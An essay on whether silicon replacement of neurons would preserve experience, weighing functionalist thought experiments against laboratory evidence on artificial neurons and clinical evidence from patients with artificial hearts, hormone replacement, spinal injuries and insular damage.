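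Whether replacement could remove a pain's unpleasantness but leave the sensation depends on what unpleasantness is. On one view, a pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop for its own sake. If wanting depends on functional organisation, the surgeons have preserved Henrietta's wish for relief, and her pain is as unpleasant as ever if she feels the sensation at all. A metabolic theorist who thinks that only the unpleasantness would fade has to reject this view and say that unpleasantness is a further quality, which normally causes or accompanies the wish for relief. Henrietta would then want her pain to end more than anything else, although it hardly felt bad.

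## Laboratory evidence on whether non-living parts can do a neuron's work

The cases of Joe and Henrietta assume that each new part does what the old one did. If it doesn't, their thoughts and behaviour may change along with their feelings, and neither of them need be calmly and completely wrong about anything. Whether chips could match neurons this well is partly an experimental question. The evidence is patchier than it can look in the philosophical debate, because one of the results Seth relies on comes from computer models rather than measurements on cells.

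### Functional sameness as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith credits his doubts about replacement to the philosopher Rosa Cao, who sat in on a course he was teaching at Harvard around 2006 and objected to the idea that biological details are irrelevant to the mind. His own version of the objection is that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in different hardware doesn't really make sense. One can describe what a brain does coarsely or finely, and two systems that match on a coarse description will differ on a fine one, so we can only say that they are similar to some degree.

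Godfrey-Smith's simplest example is timing. In a brain, it often matters how long a process takes and which processes happen together, though functionalists have tended to treat minds like word processors, which can run on both fast and slow computers. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or let two parallel processes drift slightly out of step. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of how far a "perfect" duplicate may deviate like this is badly posed. The same goes for a few extra ions, or an arm that rises a millimetre higher than last time.

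In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers says that a simulated brain would include any physical process that "makes a difference in how the brain functions". Godfrey-Smith says that even an extra millisecond is a tiny difference, and that it also makes a tiny difference to experience if the process behind the experience lasts a millisecond longer. Chalmers's definition of an isomorph faces the same difficulty. It requires a description detailed enough to determine what a system is disposed to do, but Godfrey-Smith notes that dispositions can also be coarse or fine. Two people may both be disposed to wave back at a friend, yet differ in how quickly they do it and how much the gesture varies from day to day.

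Replacing one neuron would make almost no difference, but Godfrey-Smith expects the differences to accumulate as surgeons replace more. A brain changes over the months anyway, so to judge whether replacement leaves someone "unchanged", we have to compare what would happen if the neurons stayed with what would happen if chips replaced them. He thinks the two histories would diverge, and that we would then have no reason to believe that experience would be the same in both.

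This removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that experience would fade, and the fading argument may not need the guarantee. Suppose Joe answers questions twenty milliseconds late and gestures a little differently, but still calls the uniforms bright red. If he is seeing murky brown, he is as wrong as he was before. He would avoid the error only if the differences changed what he says or believes about his experience, and such a short delay gives no reason to expect that.

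Godfrey-Smith can answer that the differences in behaviour are only symptoms of what he thinks are many internal differences. He notes that the replacement argument was supposed to hold constant all the thinking behind the behaviour. If Joe's thinking has changed too, his judgement of his own experience may be impaired. The reply is fair, but its strength depends on how large the internal changes are and which parts of Joe's thinking they affect.

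### The brain's own noise

Chalmers had already considered imperfect copies in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and he raised the passage when Godfrey-Smith presented these ideas at a New York University event in 2023. As Godfrey-Smith reports the argument, random processes affect everything a brain does, so any operation could have a range of results. An artificial copy only has to produce a result within that range. Its output may differ from what the brain would have done on that occasion, but the brain could have done the same thing if the noise had been different. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive capacities.

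Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is itself a fine-grained feature of how living systems work. He adds that neurons change with use, so the rules a copy would have to follow keep changing too. The effects compound over time, and comparing a single operation of the brain with one of the copy misses this.

Compounding alone can't settle the matter, because noise also compounds in living brains. If a person's morning were rerun with only the noise changed, the person would probably be thinking about something different by noon. We should therefore compare the copy's history with the whole range of histories the living brain might have had.

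A small constant lag can take the copy outside that range over a long chain of operations. Suppose each operation in the brain has a random timing error with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. A chip has the same random error plus a constant lag of 0.1 milliseconds, which is too small to stand out in any single operation. Over n independent operations, the random error grows to about √n milliseconds, while the lag grows to 0.1n. The two are equal after 100 operations. After 10,000, the lag is 1,000 milliseconds and the random spread is only about 100, so the chip is far outside the brain's range.

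Errors don't add up this simply in real brains, because the senses keep correcting the brain's timing. But the calculation suggests that Chalmers is right about copies that change with use as neurons do and make only random errors, and that Godfrey-Smith is right about copies with a consistent bias, such as a chip that never changes with use.

### Nitric oxide and the upkeep of cells

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, asks how many materials could do what a brain does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had supposed it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with very different physical make-up share psychological properties. Cao thinks this is much less likely than it seemed in 1967, because a thing's function limits what it can be made from, and neuroscientists have since found that brains do far more than send electrical pulses.

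Cao illustrates the point with colour. A brain's greyish-pink hue does nothing for its owner, but the laws of nature plausibly rule out a green duplicate, because no collection of materials that look green together could do everything that brain tissue does. Greenness itself would not prevent thought. Cao can therefore hold that materials matter while remaining a functionalist, and she jokingly calls herself a chauvinistic one.

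Nitric oxide, a small signalling molecule that Godfrey-Smith also discusses, is one of Cao's examples. Most signals reach a neuron at particular places on its surface, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes, so a chip that copied only what happens at those places would not copy everything. Seth, explaining the example, says that a silicon replacement would have to detect the molecule, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of locations. He adds that dopamine and noradrenaline, which also carry signals between neurons, act over large areas of the brain.

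Nitric oxide complicates Chalmers's procedure, in which biochemistry remains only at the edges of a silicon region. Chips deep inside the region would still need information about the nitric oxide that nearby living cells release, and those cells would need the nitric oxide that the replaced neurons would have released. The problem is worst in the middle of the series, where silicon and living tissue meet in the most places. Once no living neurons remain, a single program could calculate the concentration of nitric oxide throughout the brain and send each chip its local value.

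Cao doubts that a program could do this in enough detail. She notes that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. If a simulation is less efficient than the original by enough orders of magnitude, it may be physically impossible in the time and space available. But a copy might not need to follow every protein, just as a weather forecast doesn't follow every molecule of air. How much detail it would need is unknown, and may differ between colour vision and hunger.

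Her other main claim is that evolution has tangled the brain's signalling with its upkeep. ATP, which carries energy inside cells, also works as a signal between them. Astrocytes, the glial cells that help feed neurons, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species* (2026) gives a more recent example. Its computer model treats each spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other cells) as both using up ATP and adding calcium to the mitochondria, the compartments where the cell makes most of its ATP. The calcium speeds up several steps of ATP production, then decays with a time constant of 7 seconds in normal cells and 20 seconds in cells that have less of a protein called Letm1. A chip that copied only the spike would miss this calcium change, which lasts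 thousands of times longer than the spike.

Cao also gives reasons to think a replacement might work. Brains regulate their own activity, so they can compensate for parts that work slightly differently, and some philosophers think this is enough for different materials to support the same mental states. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the patterns that matter in the brain to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. A replacement could get many details wrong and still preserve such patterns, if they exist, but Cao isn't sure that they do. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities in restricted conditions, and calls some existing successes striking. Her doubts are mainly about copying everything a mind does in ordinary life.

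### Spikes that may protect neurons

Neurons often fire without an apparent trigger in sleeping animals, slices of brain tissue and laboratory cultures, even though each spike uses energy. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of this firing protects neurons by using up surplus energy, because a neuron that uses too little for too long may poison itself.

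The proposal depends on how mitochondria work. They pass electrons along a chain of proteins, which pushes protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme that uses them to turn ADP, the spent form of ATP, back into ATP. Some electrons always escape from the chain and create reactive oxygen species, which act as signals in small amounts and damage the cell in larger ones. More electrons escape when the cell is working hard, because more are passing through, and also when it is nearly idle, because ADP runs short, ATP production stalls and the electrons back up. Chintaluri and Vogels assume that neurons are especially at risk of damage when nearly idle, since they keep no long-term energy reserves and have to be ready for sudden demand.

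To model it, they extended an existing mathematical description of mitochondria. Let R be the level of reactive oxygen species, A the amount of ATP in the mitochondria and G the strength of the proton gradient, with A and G on a scale from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, R moves towards a steady value R* at a rate set by a time constant τ:

dR/dt = (R* − R)/τ, where R* = [AG/a + (1 − A)(1 − G)/b]³.

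The constants a and b set the weight of the two dangers. If both constants equal 1, R* is about 0.55 when A and G are both 0.9, 0.125 when both are 0.5, and about 0.55 when both are 0.1, so the safest condition is in the middle.

A neuron that spiked whenever R was high would deplete itself further if it were already short of energy, so its firing must also depend on whether it has too much ATP or too little. Chintaluri and Vogels therefore use a metabolic signal, M = R × (A − A₀), where A₀ is the ATP level at which R is lowest. When M rises above an upper threshold, the model neuron has harmful molecules and spare energy, and it fires. When M falls below a lower threshold, the neuron is short of energy and stays silent even if other cells are prompting it to fire. Single spikes at a low rate are enough to remove a surplus if each spike uses a lot of energy, but the neuron fires in bursts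 if each uses little. Chintaluri and Vogels list more than fifteen biochemical pathways through which real ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's firing, might respond to its metabolic state.

They then built a network of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory model neurons, each receiving signals from a random 2 per cent of the others. While the network had outside input, it fired rapidly and ran short of energy, and the metabolic signal damped its activity. When the input stopped, the network fell silent. Surplus energy then built up until a few neurons fired and set off the rest in an avalanche. The avalanches could recur indefinitely, and their durations followed a power law, as they do in recordings of spontaneous activity in living tissue. Earlier models of this kind needed continual outside input to stay active.

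The best direct evidence comes from a small group of neurons that help fruit flies fall asleep. Experiments published in 2019 showed that reactive oxygen species change a molecule attached to one of these cells' potassium channels. The channel then closes more slowly, so the cell recovers faster after each spike and fires more. Chintaluri and Vogels reproduced the change in a model neuron. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (2025) reports that sleep loss markedly changes the activity of these cells' genes for mitochondrial components, and links a surplus of electrons in the mitochondria to sleep.

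| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Very high and very low energy demand both increase reactive oxygen species | Measurements on heart mitochondria; no observations of the low-demand case in neurons when the 2023 paper appeared |
| Reactive oxygen species alter a channel and increase firing in the fly's sleep-control neurons | Measurements on flies, which a model neuron reproduces |
| A neuron's own spikes lower its reactive oxygen species when demand is low | Model, with indirect experimental support |
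| Such spikes can keep a network active without outside input | Model with 10,000 neurons |
| Silencing a naturally active neuron increases its reactive oxygen species and shortens its life | Untested prediction |

Chintaluri and Vogels also suggest testing their theory by using an electric current to silence Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. They predict that blocking the channel through which calcium enters mitochondria would make neurons fire more, if the cells had plenty of ATP. *Neuronal Mitochondrial Calcium Uniporter (MCU) Deficiency Is Neuroprotective in Hyperexcitability* reports that neurons without this channel showed less spontaneous excitation, which appears to contradict the prediction. But the same cells also used less oxygen and had lower levels of reactive oxygen species, so by the theory's logic they had less need to fire as a safety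 valve, and the result doesn't clearly support or refute the theory. Chintaluri and Vogels also expect exceptions, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which signal without spikes.

Seth describes the 2023 paper as "showing" that some spikes protect neurons, and concludes that one can't decouple a neuron's spiking from its metabolism. "Showing" is too strong, since Chintaluri and Vogels offer a hypothesis and say that they generated and analysed no datasets. Even if they are right, Seth's conclusion also seems too strong, because their model neurons ran on a computer, which has no mitochondria and makes no ATP. The computer calculated the metabolic variables and produced spikes when the theory predicted that a neuron would. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit* (2025) similarly couples energy supply to firing in a simulated piece of rat brain, and imitates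 ageing by lowering glucose and disturbing the mitochondria while synaptic input stays the same. If such models are accurate, a chip in Henrietta's brain could use one to time its spikes.

The chip would gain nothing from these spikes, because it has no mitochondria to protect. Someone who thinks a spike's biological purpose matters to feeling will say that the chip copies the spike but not its purpose. This objection concerns self-maintenance, not signalling, and the fly experiments don't support it over the alternative. They do suggest that a chip would have to track more of what goes on inside a neuron than Chalmers mentions in his example.

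### Energy costs

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that real-world information processing depends on material substrates because it depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not be transitive. The argument also doesn't show that thinking needs any particular material. A lamp depends on electricity, and electricity depends on a physical generator, but the lamp works equally well whether the generator runs on wind or coal.

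Thagard's figures are better evidence that replacement would be difficult. A brain runs on about 20 watts. According to a 2020 estimate he cites, an artificial neural network the size of a brain would have needed half a gigawatt on the conventional computers of the time, or 25 million times as much. Chips with a more brain-like design use far less power. IBM's TrueNorth ran a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them would need about 6 kilowatts, which is still 300 times what a brain uses, and each is much simpler than a living neuron. But the gap between the two designs suggests that energy use depends heavily on engineering, so these figures reflect particular machines more than the limits of non-living matter.

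He also doubts that chips could match the timing of neurons or fit among them inside a skull. He compares the problem to developing artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted one model, the Jarvik heart, in a patient in 1982, and decades later they were still using artificial hearts only as temporary replacements. A heart has a much simpler job than a brain region, so the comparison gives reason to doubt that neural replacement will come soon, though it has less bearing on whether replacement is possible at all.

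### What artificial neurons have matched

Engineers have copied the electrical behaviour of single neurons quite well. *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* (Santora, 2020) reports that an organic version from 2015 oversimplified the brain's signalling and was too large to implant. The article describes a silicon successor a quarter of the size of a postage stamp. The chip's designers modelled its circuit on ion channels and used recordings from neurons in the hippocampus and in the system that controls breathing. Discover's *A New Silicon Chip Might One Day Replace Damaged Brain Cells* reports that the chips and the cells responded almost identically to 60 types of electrical stimulation.

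This is a close match in electrical response, which doesn't include releasing nitric oxide, exchanging chemicals with astrocytes or growing new connections. The tests compared chips with cells but did not replace a cell with a chip, which remained a plan for treating disease. A stimulation test also lasts only as long as the recording, so it can't show whether the chip would still match the cell after the cell had gone on learning for a year, which is the comparison that matters for Godfrey-Smith's objection.

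A 2025 device from the University of Southern California imitates more of a neuron's physics. Living neurons produce spikes by moving ions such as potassium and sodium, and the device produces pulses by moving silver ions through an oxide. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* says that the device reproduces the process with high fidelity in several critical respects and needs the space of only one transistor, where conventional designs need tens to hundreds. The smaller size weakens Thagard's point about size. But the device's makers aim to improve computer chips rather than replace neurons in brains, and moving silver ions doesn't feed or repair a cell.

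In the same year, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst connected their artificial neuron to living cells, and it processed the cells' signals. The device works at about a tenth of a volt, similar to the voltage of a real spike. Replacing a neuron would be a much larger task than receiving signals from cells, because the neuron's thousands of partners would have to keep interacting with the device for years as they would with a living neuron.

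*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulations, which share only a mathematical structure with the brain, from duplicates, which have the same relevant measurable properties and work by the same relevant causal processes. By this standard, a program that calculates a neuron's voltage simulates the neuron, whereas a circuit that produces the voltage duplicates at least one of its properties. The devices are therefore partial duplicates, but it is hard to decide which properties and processes are relevant. A functionalist may think that voltage and timing are nearly enough, while Seth would add metabolism.

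Cao also warns that experiments on neurons outside the body can be misleading. Neurons in cultures grow unusual sets of receptors, and those in slices of brain tissue tend to oscillate in ways that are rare in living animals. A chip that perfectly matched a neuron in a dish might therefore not match the same neuron in a head. Replacing one of the glucose-sensing neurons involved in Henrietta's hunger would be harder still, because the replacement would have to respond to sugar and hormones as well as to electrical signals. Engineers have so far matched only a small part of what such a cell does.

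### If nature forbids the replacement

Cao acknowledges that her argument does not affect organisational invariance. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) likewise leaves open whether a silicon isomorph is technically possible. The laboratory evidence instead counts against moving easily from imagining a silicon brain to believing that silicon could be conscious.

Seth's complaint about "just imagining" a silicon brain goes further, since he thinks the laws of nature probably rule one out. Whether this is a good objection depends on what kind of impossibility he has in mind. We can learn about time by imagining a train that travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light, because the laws of physics allow it even though nobody can build one. We would learn much less by imagining a train that overtakes a beam of light, because those laws forbid it.

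Better engineering could in principle overcome most of the obstacles so far, such as chips being too big, using too much power and having too few chemical sensors. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that the laws of physics are probably computable, so a computer ought at least to be able to simulate human behaviour. Seth disputes how much follows from this, since digital simulations of continuous processes are generally inexact. A more serious difficulty is speed. A computable process may still take a thousand years to compute, and Cao's remarks about simulating proteins suggest that parts of the brain may be like this.

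Speed matters most for the half-replaced person, because a chip that works beside living neurons has to keep up with them. A complete copy of Henrietta in a simulated world could run as slowly as its makers liked, taking perhaps a month to simulate one hour. The laws of nature might therefore allow the final system but rule out the mixed ones in the middle, including Joe. The fading argument would then lose the cases it depends on. An opponent of invariance could say that the slow copy feels nothing without accepting that anyone could be as wrong about their experience as Joe.

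If the laws of nature rule out Joe, Seth's complaint seems right, because Chalmers's own principle then implies nothing about what Joe would feel. As Mogensen points out, invariance is a claim about what those laws allow, and it is consistent with isomorphs having different experiences in situations the laws rule out. If Joe is only beyond our engineering, Chalmers seems right that the argument keeps its force, because the limits of our tools don't affect what half-silicon brains would experience.

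Engineers might be able to replace part of the brain even if they could never replace all of it. The dancing argument requires replacing only about a tenth, and it would then apply to the experiences that depend on the replaced region. Colour is a plausible candidate because it may depend on a small area. Hunger is less promising because it involves hormones, blood sugar and signals from much of the body.

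Even if no chip could ever do what Henrietta's neurons do, that would give biological naturalists little support. An octopus isn't a functional isomorph of a human being, but it may well feel pain, so feeling presumably doesn't require our organisation. A machine with a quite different organisation might therefore have feelings too, unless there is some further reason why feeling requires a metabolism. Godfrey-Smith argues that we have no reason to expect experience like ours in systems made of ordinary computer materials, but he doesn't claim to show that they would have no experience at all.

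## Patients whose organs, hormones or body signals have been replaced or lost

Doctors already perform some of the outer steps of Henrietta's operations. Mechanical pumps do the work of failing hearts, tablets supply hormones that glands no longer make, and wearable devices control blood sugar. Disease and injury have also stopped some people's body signals from reaching the brain, and in a few cases have destroyed the brain regions that received them. What these patients say about how they feel is evidence about which parts of the body feelings depend on.

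A feeling might depend on an organ in several ways. Fear, for example, might need the living heart itself (the organ reading). It might need only the signals that a pounding heart sends to the brain, whatever produces them (the signal reading). Or it might need only the brain's model of the body, its running estimate of what the organs are doing, which might continue for years after the signals stop (the model reading).

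An artificial organ that sends the usual signals can test whether feeling depends on the organ itself, and a severed nerve can test whether it depends on the signals. The view that feeling depends on the brain's model of the body is much harder to refute, because anyone who still has feelings also has a working brain, which could contain that model.

### A man with two heartbeats

*The man who feels two hearts* (Couto, Salles and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on C.S., a 32-year-old man who needed a heart transplant. His heart still beat, but an external pump did the work of its left side. The pump lay on the skin of his abdomen and moved slightly at every stroke, 80 times a minute, out of step with his heart. Nerves still ran from his heart to his brain, but he could feel the pump only through his skin. Robson (2015), in *the second heart*, calls him Carlos and reports that he disliked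 the sensation. The pump's beat seemed to replace his pulse, and he had the eerie feeling that his chest had dropped into his abdomen.

The experimenters asked C.S. to tap a key in time with his heartbeat. To find out which beat he was following, they used a measure of synchronisation:

Z = |(1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ)|², where θⱼ = 2πΔTⱼ/Tⱼ.

N is the number of taps, Tⱼ is the time between beats at tap j, and ΔTⱼ is the time from the last beat to the tap. Z is 1 if every tap comes at the same point in the cycle, and near 0 if the taps fall at random points.

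| What C.S. was doing | Z for the heartbeat | Z for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping along to a recorded heartbeat | 0.52 (recording) | 0.07 |
| Following his own heart without help | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Following his own heart while hearing it through headphones | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Following his own heart without help again | 0.01 | 0.13 |

When C.S. tried to follow his own heartbeat without help, he followed the pump instead. After hearing his heartbeat through headphones, he still followed the pump more than his heart, but much less closely than before.

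The sensation of a heartbeat doesn't have to come from a living heart. In C.S. it came mostly from a plastic pump, because the pump produced the stronger signal. This counts against the organ reading for that sensation, but it is weaker evidence about feelings in the narrower sense, because a heartbeat is not good or bad in itself and C.S. still had a heart that could race when he was afraid.

Couto and colleagues also recorded the brain's electrical response to each beat of the patient's own heart and compared it with recordings from five healthy men. Paying attention to their bodies changed the healthy men's response, but not his. Couto and colleagues suggest that his heart's signals reached his brain normally but that attention failed to strengthen them. But after they removed the heart's own electrical trace from the recordings, his response differed from the healthy men's in all three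 conditions, including the two in which he wasn't attending to his body. The signals may therefore have been unusual regardless of attention.

Tests showed no change in C.S.'s mood, and he recognised other people's emotions normally. He did worse than healthy people at judging what others were thinking, at recognising accidental pain in others, and at a gambling task that supposedly draws on bodily feelings. He was also very anxious at the time, which Couto and colleagues accept might explain some of the results. With only one patient, and no tests from before the operation, it is hard to say what the pump changed.

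Unlike the pump, a total artificial heart replaces both of the heart's main pumping chambers. People who receive one wake up, talk to their families and say how they feel, so a person can have feelings without those chambers. A stricter test of the view that feelings depend on body signals would be to check whether fear feels weaker to someone whose heart can no longer pound.

### Hormones and blood sugar

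People who have lost their thyroid gland take levothyroxine, a manufactured copy of the main hormone it produced. Without it they would become tired, cold and often depressed. Most feel well on the drug, although a minority still report fatigue or low mood when their blood tests are normal. People whose adrenal glands have failed take hydrocortisone, which is the same molecule as cortisol, but the tablets reproduce its natural timing less well. Healthy adrenal glands release most of their cortisol around waking and extra under stress, whereas patients have to remember their doses and raise them when they fall ill.

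These treatments count against the organ reading, since patients can do without the gland if they have the hormone. Some patients still have symptoms, but these aren't clear evidence for the organ reading, because they might come from poor timing, an imperfect dose or another illness. The treatments provide very little evidence about whether the material of the signal matters, because the patient receives the same molecule as before, or nearly the same.

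Thyroid hormone also makes it harder to separate signals from metabolism. It controls how fast cells throughout the body use energy, so someone who thinks feelings depend on metabolism could point out that patients' moods often improve as their metabolism speeds up. But the hormone also affects how neurons work and communicate, so a better mood doesn't show which effect was responsible.

Automated insulin delivery comes closest to Henrietta's artificial pancreas. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts an insulin pump. A nonliving device thus takes over part of a regulatory loop, though the insulin is still human insulin or a slightly altered version.

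Low blood sugar typically causes trembling, sweating, a pounding heart and hunger. Much of this feeling comes from adrenaline and from nerves that respond to the shortage. People who have frequent episodes often lose these warnings because their bodies start to respond only at a lower glucose level. They may then become confused without first feeling shaky. Avoiding low blood sugar for some weeks can partly restore the warnings.

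The same blood glucose level can come with a strong feeling or almost none, depending on how the body responds. This supports the signal reading over the idea that we directly feel our cells running short of fuel. The evidence isn't conclusive, because brain cells may also adapt by taking up glucose more efficiently, which would make their fuel shortage smaller than we would infer from a blood test.

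### Emotion without a bodily reaction

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure and sweating degenerate, usually starting in middle age. A fright no longer produces the usual bodily reaction, so the brain has no reaction to sense. William James and Carl Lange suggested in the nineteenth century that emotions consist of sensing such reactions. If they were right, these patients should have little emotion left.

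For *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), Hugo Critchley and colleagues scanned the brains of patients with pure autonomic failure. The patients' brain activity differed from that of healthy people in part of the brainstem whatever the task, and in two regions of the cortex depending on the task. Their emotional responses were only subtly impaired.

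*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that such patients did as well as healthy people at the gambling task, recognising emotional faces and understanding other people's thoughts. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on how the person feels. The deficit wasn't specific to any one emotion, and the finding needs further validation, according to the study.

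The disease therefore seems to rule out a strong signal reading, on which emotion disappears when the bodily reaction does. A weaker version is still possible, on which the reaction might add something to the feeling. The evidence also fits the model reading. The 2004 study suggests that people who fall ill late in life may rely on "as if" representations, in which the brain, after decades of learning how fright affects the body, represents those effects without producing them. Someone who had lacked these reactions since birth would be a better test, though it would be hard to find out whether they meant the same thing by "afraid" as other people do.

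The disease also leaves many signals from the body to the brain intact. It mainly damages the nerves by which the brain controls the organs, so patients can still feel a full stomach but lack the bodily changes that would normally accompany strong emotion.

### Fear and anger after spinal cord injury

Spinal cord injuries interrupt signals between the brain and body in both directions, and higher injuries cut off more of the body. In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), the psychologist George Hohmann, himself a paraplegic, describes interviewing 25 men who had lived with such injuries for 2 to 17 years. He chose five men with injuries at each of five levels and asked them to compare particular emotional experiences from before and after the injury.

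Most of the men reported less sexual excitement, fear and anger. The decrease tended to be larger in men with higher injuries, and four of the five men injured in the neck said they felt much less fear. One of them had dropped a lit cigarette in bed while alone at home. He knew he could have burned to death but did not feel afraid, and described his worries as "not much but the power of thought". A student said he was afraid before a difficult exam but no longer had the shakiness or the hollow feeling in his stomach.

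The men also cried more easily at films, farewells and church services. This fits the signal reading quite well, because tears and a lump in the throat occur in the head and neck, where even the men with high injuries could still feel, whereas a hollow feeling in the stomach would come from far below the injury.

But Hohmann's method makes it hard to know how much weight to give these reports. He and a colleague expected to find less emotion, the men had to remember feelings from up to 17 years earlier, and he classified their answers himself by how strongly they worded them. An earlier interviewer, McKelligott, had found few changes in some of the same men. When Hohmann asked them about the contradiction, they told him "you are one of us" and said he would understand. They may have been more honest with him, or more willing to tell him what he expected to hear.

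*Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues, 1991) reports a study designed to avoid these problems. It included 37 patients, none injured more than nine years earlier. Trained assistants asked them about an episode of fear and one of anger since the injury, then about comparable episodes from before it. For each episode, patients marked which statements on a list applied. Some described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort.

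The 23 patients who could recall two comparable fears marked more of the mental statements after their injuries. Their average mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while their bodily score stayed at 7.6. For anger, 32 patients' average mental score rose from 14.8 to 16.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the bodily score barely changed. All the patients also rated changes in the strength, speed, duration and frequency of five emotions. Average ratings pointed to more emotion on 18 of the 20 scales, and on 16 of the 20 among patients with neck injuries.

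This is better evidence than Hohmann's because the patients described each episode separately and did not have to judge the change in a single step, but it still relies on memories from before the injury. Some of the mental statements, such as those about having no control over events and wanting help, may also measure a patient's situation more than the strength of the feeling. A person who can't run from a fire has good reason to agree with both, even if the fear is no stronger.

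The scores for bodily signs of fear are harder to interpret. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer signs, as one would expect if the injury had blocked the sensations, but the average for the whole group didn't fall. Some sensations may have come from above the injury, and others from the brain's model of what fear usually does to the body. Bermond and colleagues didn't measure bodily reactions during the episodes, so we can't tell from the scores how much each source contributed.

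### Later studies of spinal injury

Later work has not settled the disagreement. *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 59 studies of thinking and emotion after spinal injury and found that research on the intensity of emotion was scarce and inconsistent. It lists the 1991 study among those that found a reduction in intensity, but that study's main result was the reverse.

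In a 2002 study from the review, people with spinal injuries and healthy people looked at emotional pictures. The two groups didn't differ in how pleasant or arousing they found the pictures, or in how their heart rates changed. Only the healthy people's skin conductance, a measure of sweating, varied with the pictures. Mild feelings like these apparently don't depend on changes in sweating, but the study didn't test feelings in real danger, such as lying beside a burning cigarette.

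Other results support Hohmann. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* describes a study in which people with complete injuries in the neck or upper back reported less intense emotions than healthy people, and those who were less aware of their heartbeats had weaker emotional responses. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss patients who recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. This difference is useful because a person can recognise someone else's fear without feeling afraid.

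*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotional feelings "rather overwhelming". The spinal studies don't seem to justify such confidence. They show that strong emotions can survive the loss of most sensation from the body, but it remains unclear whether these emotions become less intense.

Some signals from the body still reach the brain after a spinal cord injury. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones still arrive in the blood. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems* presents a theory that the rhythms of the organs are integral to consciousness. It accepts that people with injuries at the very top of the cord remain fully aware, but holds that the injury changes the content of consciousness while preserving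 its core. These patients are therefore not counterexamples to the theory, but its claim about content depends on results over which Hohmann and Bermond disagree.

### Pain after the loss of both insulae

The insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, receives many signals from inside the body. Some neuroscientists have proposed that all human feeling depends on it. If the brain has a single model of the body, the insula is an obvious place for it. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) studied a man who lost both insulae to a viral infection of the brain. They found all aspects of his feelings intact and proposed that basic feelings arise in lower parts of the brain.

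A more detailed test of pain involved another survivor of the same infection, known as Roger. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports that he had lost 90 per cent of his insular cortex, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and both amygdalae entirely. Brain scans often link these regions with the unpleasantness of pain. On each of four days, he put a hand in water at 0 °C and continuously rated either the intensity or the unpleasantness of the pain. He also put the hand in comfortably warm water each day. A curtain hid the water, and he did not know beforehand which temperature was coming.

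Roger's ratings reached 10 out of 10 in three of the four cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His heart rate rose, his face showed a normal degree of pain, and he complained loudly. In the warm water he reported almost no pain. He seems to have felt pain and minded it, perhaps more than most people. But the healthy men were much younger on average, and his impaired control over his behaviour might have exaggerated his complaints.

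The result shows that the organ reading is too strong even when applied to some parts of the brain. It doesn't refute the model reading, because Roger's brainstem, most of his thalamus and the main cortical areas for touch had survived, and any of these might represent the state of his body. According to Feinstein and colleagues, he could also still sense his heartbeat, apparently through the areas for touch. Couto and colleagues describe an experiment in which numbing the skin of his chest impaired this ability, so he was relying on his skin, as C.S. was. The same treatment had no effect on healthy people.

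Studies of other patients suggest that the insula normally does contribute. *Disentangling interoception* describes a stroke patient with insular damage who was poor at sensing heartbeats but processed external signals normally. Feinstein and colleagues mention six stroke patients who had pain asymbolia after damage to one insula, though the damage often extended into neighbouring regions and nobody has replicated the finding.

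Timing might explain part of the difference. Doctors tested those six patients soon after their strokes, whereas Roger fell ill at 28 and was 55 at the time of the pain study, so his brain had many years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues argue that if other regions could take over, the missing ones were never necessary. Their argument holds in the sense relevant to replacement, but the regions that took over were also made of living neurons.

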